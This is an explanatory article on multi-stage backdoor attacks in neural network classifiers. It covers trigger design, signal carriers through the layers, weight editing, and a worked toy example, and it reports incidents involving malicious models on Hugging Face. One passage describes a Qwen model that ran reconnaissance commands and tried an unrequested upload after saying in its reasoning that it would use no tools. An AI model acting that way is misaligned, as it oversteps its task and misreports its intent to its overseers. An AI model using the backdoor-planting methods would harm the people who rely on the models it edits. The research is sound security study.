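# Multi-stage backdoor attacks on neural networks: the trigger, the signal carried through the layers, and the target class

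## What a neural network backdoor is and who is able to plant one

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular change, called the trigger. The network then gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance, but otherwise works normally. Most of the research, which began in 2017, concerns image classifiers, where the attacker's answer is a label called the target class. The standard example is a traffic-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but outputs "speed limit" when a stop sign has a yellow square stuck on it.

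An attacker builds a multi-stage backdoor in three parts: a trigger that produces a signal inside the network, changes to the middle layers that carry the signal forward, and a final step that turns the signal into the target class, the label the attacker chose. The terms needed to describe these parts can be introduced with one small network.

### The parts of an image classifier

The network is the handwritten-digit classifier that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg attacked in *BadNets* (2017). It takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers, and sorts it into one of ten classes, the digits 0 to 9.

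Between image and answer lie the layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In most of this network the function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2. It turns the inputs 1 and 4 into 0, because the sum is −2 and ReLU cuts it off. The outputs of a layer are its activations. In symbols, the activations of layer *i* are

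aᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where a₀ is the image, Wᵢ holds the layer's weights and bᵢ its biases.

The first two layers of the digit classifier are convolutional. Each neuron receives only a small patch of the image, and many neurons share one set of weights, so the layer can detect the same patterns anywhere in the image. These two layers, called the feature encoder, reduce the image to 512 numbers called features. The next two layers, called the classification head, are fully connected, which means that every neuron receives every number from the layer before. The last layer produces ten scores called logits, one for each digit, and the classifier outputs the digit with the highest logit.

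A network's weights normally come from training rather than being set by hand. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts its weights and biases, together called its parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct labels. A copy of this network trained without a backdoor classifies 99.5% of digits correctly. It has about 281,000 parameters, and no single parameter has a purpose that a person can read.

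### The two conditions, and why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A backdoor has to work, and it has to leave everything else alone. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, write this as two conditions on a backdoored classifier f̃ with trigger Δ and target class *t*, for a random input *x* with true label *y*:

- Attack success: P[f̃(x + Δ) = t] ≥ 1 − ε_atk, where y ≠ t
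- Preserved clean accuracy: P[f̃(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε + c

Here ε_atk is the small share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, ε bounds the error rate of the original classifier, and *c* is the extra error that the backdoor may add before a user would notice.

The corresponding measurements are the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class, and the clean accuracy, which is the share of untriggered inputs that it classifies correctly. Papers compute the attack success rate in slightly different ways. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, use test images from every class except the target. The formula that Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* uses the whole test set. By that formula,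 a perfectly accurate classifier without a backdoor would score 10% on ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Including those images barely changes the rate for an attack that succeeds 99% of the time, but it makes a weak attack look more effective than it is.

The second condition is not fixed, because *c* depends on what the user knows. Choudhary and colleagues report that their attack lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A user would probably question an 8-point loss if they had the original model's score, but might not otherwise.

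Ordinary testing checks only the second condition. A user measures accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training, and accepts the model if the score is high enough. Those examples do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor never fires and the score reflects none of it. Gu and colleagues made sure of this in the digit experiment by putting the trigger in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every image of the dataset. Trying out triggers blindly is hopeless in general: there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white patterns on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. (Defenders have better methods than blind search, and a later section covers them.)

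### BadNets

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave them the labels they wanted, and trained the network on the mixture. One trigger was a single bright pixel, which they tested on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the poisoned images, and was sometimes below it.

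The same paper also tested the attack on photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger were classified as speed-limit signs. To test the attack outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

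The paper describes the backdoored networks' accuracy on clean images as comparable to the honest network's, and the averages are close, at 87.1% to 90.2% against 90.0%. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately and had an honest network for comparison would have had reason to investigate, though nothing would have pointed to a backdoor in particular.

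Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. To test whether those neurons would survive a change of task, they retrained the network on Swedish signs as a downstream user might, keeping the convolutional layers and training new fully connected ones from scratch. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one derived from a clean original. With the trigger present, the scores were 61.6% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived in a much weaker form, reducing accuracy without favoring a particular target class. The 25-point drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which the researchers scaled up the weights leading into the trigger-sensitive neurons before passing the network on. That step was a small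 instance of weight editing, which means planting or altering a backdoor by changing a trained network's parameters directly.

### Three kinds of attacker

What an attacker can do depends on where in a model's production he or she gets in.

The attacker with the least access can tamper only with the training data, for example by leaving doctored images on the internet for someone else to collect and train the network on. Guo and colleagues call this partial control. Such an attacker may know the architecture and training settings but cannot change them or edit the trained weights. Because the trainer can inspect the data and easily spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit", the attacker has reason to use faint triggers, correct-looking labels and few doctored images. A small number can be enough. Guo and colleagues describe a 2017 face recognition experiment in which the trigger was a pair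 of black-framed glasses. About one training sample in 10,000 carried the trigger, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by running the training for someone else. Training is expensive, so users hand it to outside companies. BadNets assumes that the user specifies the architecture, the trainer returns the parameters, and the user accepts them if the accuracy on private validation data reaches an agreed level. The trainer controls everything except the architecture and the validation data, and may even write a loss that rewards the backdoor. The user never sees the training data as the trainer used it, so any check has to start from the finished model.

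Weight editing requires no training run. The attacker takes a finished model, possibly someone else's, changes some of its parameters and publishes the result. This requires white-box access, meaning full sight of the architecture and parameters, which everyone has for a model with downloadable weights. The multi-stage backdoor is planted by this third kind of attacker. In the version that Choudhary and colleagues study, the attacker also knows what kind of data the model was trained on, has some sample images, and edits only the fully connected layers, leaving the feature encoder unchanged. Guo and colleagues mentioned direct weight changes in 2021 but set them aside as inflexible and of limited interest, which now looks mistaken.

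Some published classifications divide attackers differently. Choudhary and colleagues group the dishonest trainer and the editor together as supply-chain attackers, since both deliver a finished model to a user who did not see how it was made. Abbasi and colleagues add attackers who change the weights after deployment, for instance by flipping single bits in a computer's memory.

### What the person who downloads a model holds and lacks

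Someone who downloads a model has every parameter, can run any input through it and record every activation, and usually has some clean test data. Choudhary and colleagues assume a defender who also has access to the data distribution and knows how the attack works in general. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the random choices the attacker made while planting the backdoor, and has no trustworthy record of the training. Customers who use a model through an online service are worse off because they see only its inputs and outputs.

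Comparing a published model's weights with the original's may not expose a backdoor, because many published models are openly modified copies. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. These are language models from which someone has removed the internal direction that makes them refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because the declared edit already changes the weights, a difference from the original doesn't show whether the uploader also made an undeclared one.

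Reliance on such repositories has grown a great deal since BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues used the Caffe Model Zoo as their example of a popular source. Anyone can publish on Hugging Face, which held about 3.27 million public model repositories by late November 2026. Companies often download weights to avoid having to trust a provider. Cohere's October 2026 post, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, describes their reasoning that if a model runs on their own servers, their data cannot leave the premises. It cites Hugging Face's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year before March 2026. Cohere sells competing models and so has an interest in the post's argument, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Running a model on one's own hardware controls where the data goes by default, but not what the weights compute when an input contains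 the trigger.

### Has anyone found one in a released model?

The malicious models documented in public repositories carry ordinary malicious code outside the weights, which is a different problem from a neural network backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. GGUF is a file format for running language models locally. In some of these files, the attacker had appended a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software loading the model never reads. In others, the malicious code was in the chat template, a small script that formats the conversation before the model receives it.

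One of those templates inserted a hidden instruction when a trigger phrase appeared, so from the outside it behaved much like a backdoor. The difference is that a person can read and delete a template without changing the weights. In another, cruder case from November, a fake model repository contained a credential-stealing program in place of weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the case, drawing on research by the security company JFrog.

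The closest thing to a suspected backdoor in the weights themselves is an incident that Cohere described in a post. Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with more than three million downloads, on a task that asked for a rule to detect malware. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model instead ran commands that listed a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools were installed and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. Cohere said that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 and that it could not tell whether the cause was intent or a leftover from training. Alibaba had not commented by the next day, according to KIberblick's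 *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

The case for a backdoor is weak when judged by the two conditions. Nobody has identified a trigger, so there is no attack success rate to measure. Rarity alone is not evidence against a backdoor, since a backdoor has no effect when its trigger is absent. But Cohere ran the same prompt again and got a normal detection rule, which a trigger in the prompt should have prevented unless it worked only some of the time.

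In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point then replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times. The model filled in 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, which fits badly with a planted instruction to send data to one fixed address. But as Wes (2026) points out in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, the replays begin after the model has started the command, so they don't measure how often it would start one unprompted. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe attempted action but does not prove a backdoor, which seems right.

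None of these investigations confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a released model outside research. This is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because a backdoor that meets both conditions shows no sign in normal use, and Düzgün's scan, the only one of these to cover all of Hugging Face, checked templates and stray bytes but not the weights.

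## The three stages and how they fit together

A trigger changes the input pixels, and its effect has to survive every layer of the network to change the logits, which determine the network's answer. When an attacker poisons the training data, training produces weights that carry this effect through the layers, but in a multi-stage backdoor the attacker deliberately designs how the effect gets through. Choudhary and colleagues give three conditions for this: one on the trigger, one on each hidden layer of the classification head, and one on the last layer.

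### The three conditions

All three conditions refer to a carrier, the direction in a layer's activations that holds the backdoor signal. If the feature encoder produces 512 features, the first carrier, s₁, is a list of 512 numbers whose squares add up to 1. In the basic version of the attack, most of these numbers are zero, and the attacker picks the positions of the nonzero ones at random. For an image *x* with features φ(x), multiplying each feature by the matching number in s₁ and adding the products gives the features' component along the carrier, written ⟨φ(x), s₁⟩.

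The condition on the trigger Δ, which the paper calls trigger activation, is that adding it to any clean image raises this component by at least β₁:

⟨φ(x + Δ), s₁⟩ − ⟨φ(x), s₁⟩ ≥ β₁

β₁ is the signal strength at the input to the classification head. The attacker searches for a trigger to which the unchanged encoder already responds in the right way. The condition compares the same image with and without the trigger, so it doesn't limit how much of the carrier the clean image already contained.

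The features then enter the classification head, which has *L* layers. Let zᵢ be the numbers that enter layer *i* on a clean image, and W̃ᵢ the layer's edited weights. Every layer before the last must turn a signal along its own carrier sᵢ into a signal along a new carrier sᵢ₊₁ in its output. This is signal propagation:

⟨ReLU(W̃ᵢ(zᵢ + βᵢsᵢ)), sᵢ₊₁⟩ − ⟨ReLU(W̃ᵢzᵢ), sᵢ₊₁⟩ ≥ βᵢ₊₁, for i = 1, …, L − 1

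Both terms use the edited weights, so the difference measures the trigger's effect and excludes the edit's effect on clean images. Each layer needs its own carrier because its neurons do not correspond one to one with those of the previous layer. The attacker creates the new carrier by adding a multiple of sᵢ to the weights of each of a few neurons, which makes them sensitive to the signal. The neurons that received the largest positive multiples form sᵢ₊₁. The attacker also adds random noise to the edited weights, which does not help carry the signal but matters for detection. The signal may shrink as it passes through the layers, as long as enough of it reaches the end.

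In the last layer, the signal has to give the target class *t* the highest logit. This is targeted misclassification:

argmax W̃_L(z_L + β_L s_L) = t

Here argmax means the class with the highest score. The attacker adds the largest positive multiple of s_L to the target class's weights, so the signal raises that class's logit the most.

The three conditions describe an idealised trigger that moves activations only along the carrier, as in the expression zᵢ + βᵢsᵢ. A real trigger also shifts other features. The trigger activation condition sets a minimum for movement along the carrier but doesn't limit these other shifts, which could lower the target's logit or raise a competitor's. The conditions don't ensure clean accuracy either, so Choudhary and colleagues separately assume that clean activations have only a small component along each carrier.

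The paper calls its overall plan "meet-in-the-middle", a term from *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021). The attacker chooses a layer, adjusts the trigger until it produces a signal there, and adjusts the weights from that layer onwards. In the version by Choudhary and colleagues, the chosen layer is where the encoder ends and the classification head begins.

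### A toy network

A classification head with four features, three hidden neurons and two classes, A and B, is small enough to check by hand. Neuron 1 outputs feature 1, neuron 2 outputs feature 2, and neuron 3 outputs 0.1 times feature 1. All three use ReLU and have no biases. A clean image of class A has the features (2, 1, 0, 0), so the neurons output 2, 1 and 0.2. Class A's logit is the output of neuron 1, and class B's is the output of neuron 2. Neuron 3 is not connected to either logit. The network therefore predicts A, by 2 to 1.

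The attacker wants the network to classify triggered images as B and chooses the carrier s₁ = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, which lies entirely in the two features that the network does not use. The first edit adds 2s₁ to neuron 3's weights in the hidden layer, changing them from (0.1, 0, 0, 0) to about (0.1, 0, 1.41, 1.41). The second edit connects neuron 3 to class B in the last layer with a weight of 1.5. A trigger with signal strength β = 1 changes the features to about (2, 1, 0.71, 0.71).

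| Network | Image | Neuron 3 | Logit of A | Logit of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Original | With trigger | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Edited | Clean | 0.2 | 2 | 1.3 | A |
| Edited | With trigger | 2.2 | 2 | 4.3 | B |

In the edited network, the trigger moves the features by 1 along the first carrier, and the edit multiplies that movement by 2, which raises neuron 3 by 2. The second carrier is neuron 3 alone, s₂ = (0, 0, 1), so the signal strength there is β₂ = 2. The last layer multiplies this by 1.5, which adds 3 to class B's logit.

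The attack needs all three parts. The trigger has no effect on the original network because features 3 and 4 have no weight in it. If the attacker edits only the last layer, neuron 3 stays at 0.2 and B's logit stays at 1.3 even with the trigger present. If the attacker edits only the hidden layer, neuron 3 rises to 2.2, but it has no connection to B.

Real triggers can have some effect even without the edits. Choudhary and colleagues tried theirs on three kinds of unedited classifier: a small convolutional network, the deeper ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They trained each kind on three image datasets. In six of the nine combinations, the unedited classifier assigned fewer than 3% of triggered images to the target class. In the other three, the average was between 12% and 29%, so the trigger alone may account for part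 of the attack's success there.

Neuron 3 is convenient for the attacker because the original network doesn't use it. Many parts of trained networks are nearly as dispensable. Hong and colleagues found that they could manipulate about 90% of the individual filters in a convolutional network (a filter is a set of weights shared by a group of neurons) and lose less than 5% accuracy.

### Why a weak trigger needs larger edits

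The toy network also shows how the stages trade off against one another. Suppose the hidden-layer edit adds *a* times the carrier to neuron 3's weights, and the new connection to class B has weight *b*. For the image above, class B's logit is then

1 + b(0.2 + aβ).

With a = 2 and b = 1.5, this equals 1.3 + 3β. It exceeds class A's logit of 2 only if β is above about 0.23, so a weaker trigger fails.

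Suppose the best trigger the attacker can find reaches only β = 0.1. One remedy is to raise *b* above 2.5. But neuron 3 outputs 0.2 even on the clean image, so the stronger connection also raises B's clean logit, from 1.3 to 1.5. At *b* = 5 the clean image's two logits are equal, and any further increase makes the network classify the image as B without a trigger.

The other remedy is to raise *a*. With a = 5 and *b* back at 1.5, the weak trigger brings B's logit to 2.05 and the attack works. The clean image's logit for B stays at 1.3, but only because that image has exactly zero in features 3 and 4. A second clean image of class A, with features (2, 1, 0.1, 0.1), has a component of about 0.14 along the carrier. Under the original edit its logit for B is 1.72, so the network still classifies it as A. With a = 5 that logit rises to 2.36, and the network misclassifies the image.

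No other choice of *a* and *b* solves this. The second image naturally contains more of the carrier than the weak trigger adds to the first, so any edit that makes the network classify the first image as B when the trigger is present will also make it classify the second as B without a trigger. The attacker needs a stronger trigger or a different carrier.

Choudhary and colleagues likewise note that a smaller β₁ requires larger weight changes. They also measured the carrier's component in clean images, using 512 test images for each trained classifier. The average component was 0.11 to 0.18 of the features' overall length in the Vision Transformers and 0.20 to 0.31 in the two convolutional architectures. (For the toy network's second image it is 0.06.) The backdoor reduced clean accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in the Vision Transformers and by 5.9 to 9.1 points in the convolutional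 networks. The 9.1-point drop, for ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, exceeds the 8.5-point maximum given in the paper's introduction.

One would expect this pattern from the toy network, but it is weak evidence. The architectures differ in many other ways. The measurement also ignores sign, so it also counts clean images whose features point away from the carrier.

### Which backdoors are multi-stage

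A backdoor is multi-stage if the attacker chose the carriers and built all three parts, which includes changing at least one intermediate layer so that it passes the signal on.

Besides the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, two earlier ones clearly qualify. Hong and colleagues build what they call a decision path. They pick neurons that matter little for accuracy, strengthen the weights leading into them until their activations on clean and triggered images hardly overlap, and connect them to the target class's logit. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, use a single neuron per layer, much like neuron 3 in the toy network. The first layer's neuron acts as a switch that responds to the trigger but rarely to clean images. The neurons in the middle layers amplify its output, and the last layer's weights make the amplified signal raise the target class's logit and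 lower all the others. This attack needs no sample images. Both attacks can start editing in the network's first layer, whereas the attack by Choudhary and colleagues leaves the encoder unchanged.

Researchers also use "stage", "phase" and "multi" for things unrelated to a route through the layers. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, plant backdoors for several target classes at once and give each class several triggers, any one of which is enough. Their method poisons the training data and doesn't specify what should happen inside the network. In other attacks, the stages are parts of the input or periods of time. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes triggers made of several pieces that must all be present, as well as attacks that unfold over time, such as one that records exposures to its trigger and stays dormant for a while before acting.

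Having two phases does not make a backdoor attack multi-stage either. In *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning* (2022), Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran first train the backdoored network to imitate a clean network's outputs, then train it against a detector. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) uses one kind of trigger to plant the backdoor and another to activate it. In both cases, the phases are steps the attacker takes, and training still determines how the finished network carries the signal.

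### Attacks that change only the last layer

An attacker who edits only the output layer builds no middle stage. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes an attack of this kind. Its "three major steps" are the attacker's actions rather than stages of the backdoor: generating a trigger, working out which bits of the stored weights to change, and flipping those bits in the computer's memory. The attacker designs the trigger to produce high values in chosen neurons that feed the last layer, and flips only bits in that layer's weights. *Aegis* (2023) contrasts this with ProFlip, a related attack that can flip bits in any layer. ProFlip would count as multi-stage only if its changes to intermediate layers passed the signal on.

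Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, come closer to the boundary. They add an extra layer just before the output layer, train the network, and then alter the extra layer's weights to amplify a direction that separates one class from another. The network then has an edited layer followed by an output layer, as the toy network does. But the extra layer has no ReLU at this stage, so multiplying the two layers' weights together gives a single layer that computes the same thing. Eggen and colleagues merge the layers this way, so the finished model differs from its clean counterpart only in the output layer.

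The toy network's two edits would also merge into one if its hidden layer had no ReLU. The attacker could add three times the carrier directly to class B's weights on the features, along with a weight of 0.15 on feature 1, and the triggered image would again score 4.3. With ReLU, no single layer can reproduce the combined effect of the hidden and last layers, so a signal that starts in the features needs a separate relay.

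Only three of the nine combinations that Choudhary and colleagues tested involved a multi-stage backdoor. Their ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer models have a classification head with only one layer, so L is 1, the signal propagation condition applies to no layer, and the attack goes directly from the trigger to the last step. The three multi-stage tests used the small convolutional network, which has two fully connected layers and therefore one hidden layer to relay the signal. The theory covers longer chains, but these experiments do not show how well a signal carries through them.

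### Routes that training finds

A poisoned network also carries the trigger's effect from layer to layer, sometimes along a direction that researchers can isolate. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in poisoned Vision Transformers. They knew the trigger, so they ran the same images with and without it and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. To test whether this direction controls the backdoor, they added it to the activations of clean images in 33 models, which sent 93.7% of the images to the target class on average. Removing it from the weights lowered the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

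They also saw where the trigger's effect gathered. A Vision Transformer bases its answer on one position that collects information from the whole image. Adding the direction at that position alone generally did nothing in the early layers. It then began to work suddenly, over two or three layers whose location depended on the type of trigger.

A poisoned network can also have a carrier and a route, but training chooses them. The attacker specifies the trigger and the label, and may not know which direction connects them. In a multi-stage backdoor, the attacker edits the weights and picks the carrier, so they can choose a direction at random or one along which clean images produce little activation.

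In either kind of backdoor, the attacker's intended trigger is usually not the only one that works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of feature space that belongs to the target class, and defines an alternative trigger as any other change to the input that leads into the same region. In the toy network, for example, raising feature 3 alone by 1.41 gives the same component along the carrier as raising both features by 0.71, and B's logit is again 4.3.

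The latent backdoor in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) is the hardest case to fit into the three stages. The attacker picks an intermediate layer and optimises a trigger to make any image's activations there resemble those of the target class. The attacker then adjusts the weights up to that layer to strengthen the resemblance. Later, a user replaces the model's last layer and trains the new one for a task that includes the target class. As the new layer learns to recognise genuine members of that class, it also learns to give triggered images the same label.

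This attack tunes a trigger to a chosen layer and deliberately changes the layers before it, but it falls just outside the definition above because it relies on the victim's training to make the final connection to the target class. It also uses optimisation to set the intermediate weights, which blurs the line between editing a network and training it. Because the victim trains the final connection, the backdoor can survive the replacement of the last layer. This is a practical advantage over the attacks of Rakin and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues, whose edits would be lost.

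## The trigger: fixed patterns, optimised perturbations and the difference from adversarial examples

An attacker can change an input's pixels but can't directly change its features, so the trigger must be a pixel change that the feature encoder turns into a signal along the carrier.

### Kinds of trigger

Most triggers in the older literature come from poisoning attacks, and Abbasi and colleagues' survey sorts them by how they change the image.

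A patch replaces some pixels with fixed ones, like the yellow square on the stop sign. The patched image is (1 − *m*)x + *m*Δ, where *m* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Patches can also be real objects such as sunglasses or T-shirts, which work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into the image, giving (1 − α)x + αΔ for some small α. Warping moves pixels instead of recolouring them, and the 2021 attack WaNet did this so slightly that people did not notice. Input-specific triggers differ from image to image. A 2020 attack trained a second network to generate them, so a trigger copied from one image did not work on another.

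These changes produce different signals inside the network, even at a single neuron. Take a neuron that receives four pixels with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and has a ReLU and no bias. Image 1 is flat grey, with pixels (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and image 2 has pixels (0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5). The weighted sums are 0 and −0.4, so the neuron outputs 0 for both. With a trigger present it outputs the following:

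| Trigger | Change to the pixels | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces the last two pixels with 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Blended | Mixes in 20% of the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Added pattern | Adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Warping | Moves every pixel one place to the left and repeats the last | 0 | 0.2 |
| Input-specific | Adds the same pattern, but twice as strongly to image 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

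The added pattern raises the weighted sum by 0.4 in both images, but image 2 starts at −0.4, so the ReLU outputs 0 with or without the pattern. Warping has no effect on image 1 because it only moves pixels, and all the pixels in that image are the same grey. The input-specific trigger gives an even signal because the attacker has adjusted it to each image. Among the triggers applied in the same way to every image, only the patch gives a strong signal in both, and it is also the easiest to see.

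An attacker can also define a trigger by its effect on the network's features, using whatever pixels produce that effect. Some poisoning attacks altered images this way so that they still looked correctly labelled and the manipulation showed only in the network's internal representation of them. Multi-stage backdoors apply the same method to the trigger itself. In the 2026 attacks, the trigger is a faint pattern added to every image, and the attacker computes its pixel values from the network.

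### The Trojaning attack of 2018

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues computed a trigger from a finished model. Their attacker had downloaded the model but had none of its training data. In their main example, a face recognition network, the attacker chose the Apple logo as the trigger's shape and selected a neuron in an inner layer. A search then adjusted the colours inside the logo until the neuron's output rose from 0.1 to 10.

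The search used the gradient, which lists how much the neuron's output would rise or fall for a small change in each pixel. The computer calculated the gradient by working backwards through the layers, changed every pixel slightly to move the output as desired, and repeated both steps. Some neurons barely responded however long the search ran. Liu and colleagues found that these neurons had weak connections to the neighbouring layers, so they chose well-connected ones instead.

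The attacker then retrained the layers between the chosen neuron and the output so that activating the neuron made the network identify the target person. In place of the missing training data, the attacker used synthetic images, one for each person the network could identify. The network matched each image to its person with high confidence, even though most looked nothing like them. Across the applications tested, the attack raised the error rate on ordinary inputs by an average of 2.35 percentage points, and about 97% of inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's intended output. The attacker selected the single neuron that first carried the trigger's signal, while retraining determined the signal's path from there to the output.

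Liu and colleagues argue that an arbitrary logo makes a poor trigger because it has a small effect on most neurons and a large effect on none. The attacker would have to enlarge many weights to amplify that effect, which would damage the network's normal behaviour. When they found the neurons that responded most to a given logo and strengthened their connections to the output, the face network's accuracy fell to 65%, and only 64% of images with the logo were classified as the target. With a computed trigger and retraining, accuracy was 71.4%, and 98.5% of images with the trigger were classified as the target.

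That comparison does not isolate the trigger's effect, because the failed attempt changed only the last layer's connections, while the successful one retrained several layers. An arbitrary trigger can also work very well if the attacker controls all of the training. Gu and colleagues needed only one bright pixel. The argument applies to an attacker who starts from a trained network and wants to change as little of it as possible.

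### From one neuron to a whole layer

Hong and colleagues usually started from a fixed pattern, such as a small checkerboard, and edited the weights to follow its effect through the network. For deeper networks they used the meet-in-the-middle attack, named after a cryptographic technique that works forwards and backwards at the same time. This attack started from an ordinary pattern and adjusted its pixels to increase the total difference between the activations of clean and triggered images at a chosen layer.

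The attacker searched for a trigger that changed the activations of the whole layer as much as possible, rather than those of particular neurons as in the 2018 attack, and then picked out neurons that had responded strongly. With this method, Hong and colleagues reached success rates of 96% to 100% on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 99% on a face recognition network. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

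The network still limited the choice of pattern. The face recognition network hardly responded to anything in the corners of an image, because its training photographs showed no recognisable part of a face there. The attackers therefore used a watermark instead of a small square in the corner.

Choudhary and colleagues give the search a more specific goal. In the basic version of their attack, the attacker picks a random set of features and looks for a pattern that, averaged over sample images, raises those features a lot and changes the others as little as possible. No pixel may change by more than about 9% of the full brightness range. The search doesn't use the target class, so the same pattern could serve for any class. The weight edits determine which class the signal reaches.

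Their experiments used a different version, in which the attacker searches for the pattern that moves the features furthest in any direction, with a penalty for moving them along the direction in which the clean features already point. The attacker defines the carrier only afterwards, from the directions in which the features moved. This produces a stronger signal, because a random set of features may include many that a small change in the pixels hardly affects.

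The drawback is that the carrier overlaps more with the features of clean images. A random sparse carrier should account for about 0.09 of the clean features' length in the small convolutional network and 0.21 in ResNet-18, but the averages in the previous section are higher for both networks. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the excess to this way of choosing the carrier. In the Vision Transformers, the overlap stayed below the expected value, so the drawback depends on the encoder.

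On German traffic signs, the attack's success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to differences in the signal strength that the trigger achieved. This is plausible, but readers cannot check it because they do not report the signal strength of each run.

Eggen and colleagues start from the target class instead. Their carrier is the direction that separates it from one other class, the source, and they search for a pattern that pushes source images along that direction in the edited model. The search uses up to 500 source images and penalises large changes to the pixels. In a test on microscope images of blood cells, raising this penalty in steps reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 35%. They note that any claim of undetectability applies to the weights and not to the trigger, which someone inspecting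 the inputs might notice.

### What the search needs

A two-pixel example shows the trade-off between a strong signal and small side effects. Suppose the features' component along the carrier rises by 3 for each unit of change in pixel 1 and by 1 for each unit in pixel 2. Another feature, which the attacker wants to leave alone, changes by 3 and −1. If each pixel may change by at most 0.1, the strongest trigger raises both by 0.1, which moves the component along the carrier by 0.4 but also moves the other feature by 0.2. To cancel that side effect, the attacker has to cut the change in pixel 1 to 0.033, which halves the signal to 0.2.

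The numbers 3 and 1 are the gradient. They are the same for every image here because the example encoder is linear. In a real encoder, whether a ReLU passes a signal on depends on the image, so the gradient varies between images. A pattern that works on one image may do little to another, so the attacker averages over sample images. The search needs the encoder's architecture and weights, a way of computing gradients, and some images like those the model will be used on. Anyone who downloads a model has its architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Hong and colleagues, who needed only 50 to 250 images, assume that the attacker can find suitable ones on the internet.

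Some attacks need no images to find a trigger. In 2018, Liu and colleagues ran their search using only the model and an input that was blank outside the logo. The rest of a real image could interfere with the chosen neuron, which is partly why they confined the trigger to a small region.

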